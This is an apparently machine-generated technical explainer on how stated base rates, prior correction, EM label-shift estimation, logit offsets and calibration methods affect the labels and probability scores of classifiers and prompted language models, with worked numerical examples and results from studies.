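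Models can also answer "Unknown" instead of choosing a label. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) covers models that can do this when guessing race or gender from names. Every change to the prompt that made them give a label more often also made those labels less accurate. If a model answers "Unknown" more often for some groups than for others, the proportion of each group among its labels will be wrong, and so will any base rate taken from them.

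A base rate in the prompt can anchor a model so strongly that it gives the same output for every case. At a base rate of 1%, evidence has to be more than 99 times as common in positive cases than in negative ones before "yes" becomes the more probable label, and few clues in a short text are that strong. A model that overreacts to the rate needs even stronger evidence. An anchor can also make numerical predictions nearly constant, as GPT-4o's predictions of 17 or 18 judges out of 25 show.

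A simple check is to run the same few hundred cases under two stated rates, such as 5% and 20%, and compare the probabilities. Going from 5% to 20% should multiply the odds for each case by 4.75. A much smaller or larger increase means that the stated rate is affecting the probabilities too little or too much. If the probabilities for all the cases end up close to the stated rate, they no longer depend on the evidence in each case.

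## Correcting labels and scores after the model has answered

A script can apply the base rate after the model has answered, so the prompt doesn't have to mention it. The model then can't give the rate too much weight or copy it, and changing the rate later doesn't require a new run. But the method needs a score for every label, not just the chosen one.

### Multiplying by a ratio of rates

*Prior correction* multiplies each label's score by the ratio of its true rate to the rate that the model assumes, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

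corrected score of y = [p(y | x) · r(y) / a(y)] / Σ [p(y′ | x) · r(y′) / a(y′)], summed over every label y′

Here r is the true rate and a is the assumed rate. With two labels, this is the earlier odds calculation with one set of prior odds replaced by another.

Suppose a model scores tweets as if 40% of them were sarcastic, but the true rate is 20%. It gives the tweet about the lost bag a score of 0.58 for *sarcastic*. The correction changes this to 0.58 × 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.29, and changes the 0.42 for *not sarcastic* to 0.42 × 0.80 / 0.60 = 0.56. After rescaling so that the two scores sum to 1, the score for *sarcastic* is 0.29 / 0.85 = 0.34, so the label changes to *not sarcastic*. A tweet with a score of 0.90 drops to 0.77 and keeps its label. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.73 without changing the scores would give the same labels.

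The formula assumes that only the proportions of the labels differ between the new collection and the tweets on which the model's scores are based. Sarcastic tweets in the new collection must resemble the sarcastic tweets in the other set, and the same must be true of tweets with other labels.

For a classifier trained on labelled data, the assumed rate is the label's share of the training set. A prompted language model has no such training set, so *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) uses the model's average score for each label over a sample of unlabelled inputs, and calls this its *implicit prior*. This prior should be measured with the same prompt that will be used for labelling. If the prompt already states that 5% of messages are spam, and the script then corrects from 50% to 5%, the base rate is counted twice, and a message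 with a true spam probability of 30% would end up at 2%.

### Estimating the rate from unlabelled cases

Often nobody knows the true rate in a new collection. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, estimate it from the classifier's own scores with a version of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm:

1. Start with the assumed rate.
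2. Correct every score using the current rate.
3. Take the average corrected score as the new rate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rate stops changing.

For example, a classifier trained on equal numbers of spam and other messages gives 30% of new messages a spam score of 0.9 and the rest a score of 0.1. The average score gives a first estimate of 34% spam. Further rounds give 28% and 26%, and the estimate settles at 25%. This is correct if the scores are accurate, because the classifier would then give the high score to 90% of spam and 10% of other messages, and 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30. Counting the messages labelled as spam would give 30%.

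Saerens and colleagues trained small neural networks on three medical datasets with equal numbers of cases in each class, then tested them on data where one class made up 20% of cases. The method estimated that share at 24.8%, 18.0% and 24.6%. Correcting the scores with these estimates raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3% on diabetes, from 91.3% to 92.0% on breast cancer and from 68.0% to 75.7% on liver disorders. On artificial data, the estimates were biased towards the training set's 50%, with an estimate of 14.7% when the true rate was 10%.

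*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that EM is certain to reach the true rate only if the classifier is fully calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often it is right. Prompted language models often are not. Iqbal and colleagues tested the method on several of these models with thinking off, including Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a list of options instead of text. On the Financial PhraseBank, Jev's implicit prior for *neutral* was 41%, while 59.5% of the sentences were neutral.

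The researchers resampled the test sets to vary the label proportions, then measured the average gap between Jev's confidence and its accuracy. Without any labels, EM reduced this gap by 2.7 percentage points on financial news and 1.8 on hate speech, where it had been largest. The effect on three other datasets was not statistically significant. On hate speech, the gap averaged 27.1 points before the correction and 25.4 after it. Recalibrating Jev's scores on labelled examples before running EM reduced it to 7.1. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) also recommends recalibrating before running EM.

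EM can't detect that a model overuses a label. If the model's average score for *sarcastic* is 40% in both the sample that supplies the assumed rate and the new collection, EM stops at once and changes nothing, even if the true rate is 20%. Using the dataset's real label shares as the assumed rate did not solve this, and for every prompted model on financial news and hate speech, it left a larger gap than no correction. Fixing overuse requires outside information about the true rate, usually from labelled cases.

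Anyone who has labels can also use them for training. A Qwen3.5-4B model fine-tuned on 100 labelled examples beat Jev's macro-F1 by 8.5 points on financial news and 7.0 points on hate speech. However, Iqbal and colleagues used a larger labelled set to choose the best version of each trained model.

### Repairing collapsed scores

Some models rank the cases fairly well but add so much to one label's score that they nearly always choose it. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, from August 2026, studies this in logic tasks with the labels *true*, *false* and *unknown*. It scores each label by the log-probability of the full answer string, which includes a closing tag. On problems with new vocabulary, Qwen3.5-9B chose *unknown* for 999 of 1,000 examples, so its accuracy was at chance.

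The repair adds a fixed offset to each label's log score. One offset stays at zero, and a search picks the other two so that the predicted labels in an unlabelled sample match an assumed distribution, here one third each. The paper gives this example, where the right answer is *true*:

| Log score of each label | *Unknown* | *True* | *False* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | −3.49 | −5.89 | −6.18 |
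| Amount added | 0 | 3.25 | 1.55 |
| After the repair | −3.49 | −2.64 | −4.63 |

Adding 3.25 to a log score multiplies the probability by e^3.25, or about 26. The offsets therefore have the same effect as the ratios in prior correction, but the search chooses them by counting labels instead of averaging scores. Every example gets the same offsets, so they can help only if the raw scores already differ between examples in the right way.

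| Accuracy before and after the offsets | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Logic problems with new vocabulary | 33.3% → 57.0% | 33.3% → 60.2% |
| ProofWriter (rules in plain language) | 33.3% → 65.3% | 33.4% → 67.8% |
| FOLIO (formal logic) | 33.5% → 56.5% | 34.8% → 63.8% |
| ANLI (does one text follow from another?) | 47.8% → 57.1% | 63.8% → 63.8% |

A sample of 25 unlabelled examples worked almost as well as 1,000. Randomly shuffling the corrected labels among the examples would return accuracy to about a third, so a more even spread of labels does not fully explain the gains. However, Qwen3.5-2B gained only 4.8 points on the logic problems, and two older Pythia models showed no reliable gain on ProofWriter.

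Part of the collapse came from scoring each label's full string. On the problems with new vocabulary, comparing only the first token of each label gave Qwen3.5-9B 56.8% accuracy without offsets, close to the 60.2% it reached with them. When predictions have collapsed, it therefore makes sense to check how the script scores the labels before fitting a correction.

All the test sets had equal numbers of each label, so the assumed distribution was correct. The paper does not address what to do when the true distribution is unknown. It also speculates that reasoning prompts may prevent collapse by spreading the inference over many tokens, but does not test this. If that is right, offsets should have less collapse to correct when the prompt asks for reasoning.

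### Correcting towards equal rates

Earlier methods aimed to remove a model's preference for certain answers without estimating a base rate. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) introduced *contextual calibration* for GPT-3 and GPT-2. This method divides each label's score for the real text by its score for an input with no content, such as "N/A". With one film review prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive, where an unbiased model would give 50%. Contextual calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 points.

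But "N/A" can carry meaning. If the task is to judge whether one text follows from another, and both are "N/A", the natural answer is yes. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) therefore estimated the preference from the model's average scores over a batch of real inputs instead. It reported better results than earlier methods on more than ten tasks with PaLM 2.

Both methods treat all labels as equally common, which does harm when one label is rare. Suppose 5% of messages are spam and a model's scores are perfectly calibrated, so its average spam score is 0.05. A suspicious message has a correct spam score of 0.30. Dividing each label's score by its average gives 0.30 / 0.05 = 6 for spam and 0.70 / 0.95 = 0.74 for other mail, which rescales to 89% spam. This is too high because the method treats the correct base rate as a bias and removes it.

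In the 2026 tests, contextual calibration lowered the macro-F1 of every prompted model on financial news and hate speech, by between 7.6 and 27.0 points. One possible reason is that "N/A" really is neutral as financial news, so a high score for *neutral* is sensible and dividing by it lowers the label's score too much.

Label rates can also help to choose the examples in a prompt. Chen, Ju and Qi (2026), in *How Confident Is the First Token?*, rate each labelled example by this formula:

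uncertainty = log₁₀[H · (1 − P)² + 10⁻⁸]

The score weights the entropy of the model's first output token by how rare the predicted label is in the training set. The same entropy counts 3.6 times as much for a label with a share of 5% as for one with a share of 50%. The prompt includes the examples that the model labels correctly with the least uncertainty. If a new case has a high score, the model tries again with similar labelled examples added.

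Choosing examples this way raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on six datasets from 72.1% to 73.8%, and adding the second attempt raised it to 78.1%. Removing the label rates from the full method lowered accuracy to 74.4%. Nearly all of that drop came from one dataset, CB, where the published percentages are consistent with a test set of only 56 items. On the other five, the label rates added less than 0.2 points on average. The models could write at most ten tokens, so the experiments don't cover reasoning prompts.

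### Scores after a reasoning trace

Prior correction has little effect on scores that a reasoning trace has pushed close to 0 or 1. If the assumed rate of spam is 50% and the true rate is 5%, the correction lowers a direct score of 0.89 to 0.30, but it lowers a score of 0.999 only to 0.98, so a wrong "spam" label with that score stays in place. A score of exactly zero can't change, because any multiple of zero is zero. Even without reasoning, Jev gave the correct label a probability of zero in 0.4–7% of cases, depending on the dataset, partly because its software rounds to two decimals.

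One way around this is to use the share of votes over many traces as the score. At a 5% base rate, though, the votes for *spam* must outnumber the others by more than 19 to 1 before the corrected label is *spam*, and ten traces are too few to establish that. If all ten end in *spam*, the share is 1 and the correction leaves it at 1. A common remedy is to add a small number to each count, but the choice of number is arbitrary and can change the label. Adding one vote to each side gives odds of 11 to 1 and a corrected probability of 37%, while adding half a vote gives 21 to 1 and 53%.

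The other way is to have the model state a probability after its reasoning. Small differences near the top of the scale matter here too. The same correction turns a stated 90% into 32%, 95% into 50%, and 99% into 84%. Models tend to state round numbers, so a few labelled cases are needed to find out how often the label is right when a given model states "95%".

In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) got answer distributions for survey questions about science, US politics and values, either by sampling five answers or by asking the model what share of people would choose each option. They compared a reasoning prompt with *supervised calibration*, a regression trained on other questions to convert the model's shares into human ones. The table shows their results for prompts without demographic details, averaged over the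 three surveys. A score of 100 means that the model's distribution matches the human one exactly.

| Match with human answers | Direct | Reasoning | Direct, then calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five samples | 61.0 | 62.6 | 85.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B, five samples | 71.6 | 71.1 | 83.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stated shares | 85.4 | 86.3 | 86.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B, stated shares | 70.6 | 85.9 | 83.8 |

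Calibration worked far better than reasoning for sampled answers. For stated shares, the two worked about equally well with Claude, and reasoning worked slightly better with OLMo. When the prompt told Claude to answer as a member of a demographic group, reasoning lowered its match by 9 to 12 points on two of the surveys. Some reasoning traces exaggerated group differences, for example by starting from the claim that men report more confidence in their scientific knowledge.

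Calibration had an advantage in this comparison because the regression was fitted to human answers, which the reasoning prompt did not use. Kambhatla and colleagues also calibrated only the direct outputs, so it is unclear how much calibration would add after reasoning.

The calibrated scores may depend little on the models. On the values survey, nine of the 15 combinations of model and method in the main results got the same score after calibration, 80.3. The most likely explanation is that the regression gave every option an equal share, whatever the model's output. If so, equal shares matched people's answers better than most of the models' own distributions did.

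### Accuracy, label rates and ranking

A constant answer can be the best choice for one purpose and useless for another. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a classifier's perfectly calibrated scores fall into three bands:

| Score | Patients | With the disease |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 50 | 20 |
| 0.12 | 150 | 18 |
| 0.015 | 800 | 12 |

No patient has a score above 0.5, so "no" is always the more probable label. The next table compares this with two lower thresholds.

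| Patients labelled "yes" | Cases found | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 for "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95.0% | 0 |
| Top 50 | 20 | 30 | 94.0% | 0.40 |
| Top 200 | 38 | 162 | 82.6% | 0.30 |

Always answering "no" gives the highest accuracy. Labelling the top 50 patients "yes" matches the true rate of 5% but lowers accuracy by one percentage point, because more than half of those labels are wrong. An offset fitted to the true rate, as in the repair of collapsed scores, would lower accuracy by the same amount. On balanced logic tasks, matching the true rate hardly conflicts with maximizing accuracy.

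Summing the scores gives an estimate of how common the disease is without labelling anyone. The sum is 50 × 0.40 + 150 × 0.12 + 800 × 0.015 = 50 cases, which is the right total. Saerens and colleagues note that classification accuracy doesn't matter for its own sake in this kind of study.

A clinic that can examine only 200 patients needs a good ranking. Examining the top 200 finds 38 of the 50 cases, while a random 200 would contain about ten. Neither prior correction nor a base rate in the prompt can improve this ranking. The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a case is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 1/11 (about 0.09), and labelling the top 200 "yes" is the best of the three options despite its low accuracy.

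So even a modal share of 100% is not always an error, since these scores still separate patients with a 40% risk from those with a 1.5% risk. If the scores were unrelated to the disease, no threshold or correction could make them useful.

On the three medical datasets from 2002, always choosing the more common class would have been right 80% of the time. Even after correction with the true class rates, the networks did worse than this on diabetes (78.3%) and liver disorders (79.1%). Apart from chance variation, well-calibrated scores corrected in this way should do at least as well as that constant answer, so the networks' scores were probably inaccurate in ways that a change of base rate could not fix.
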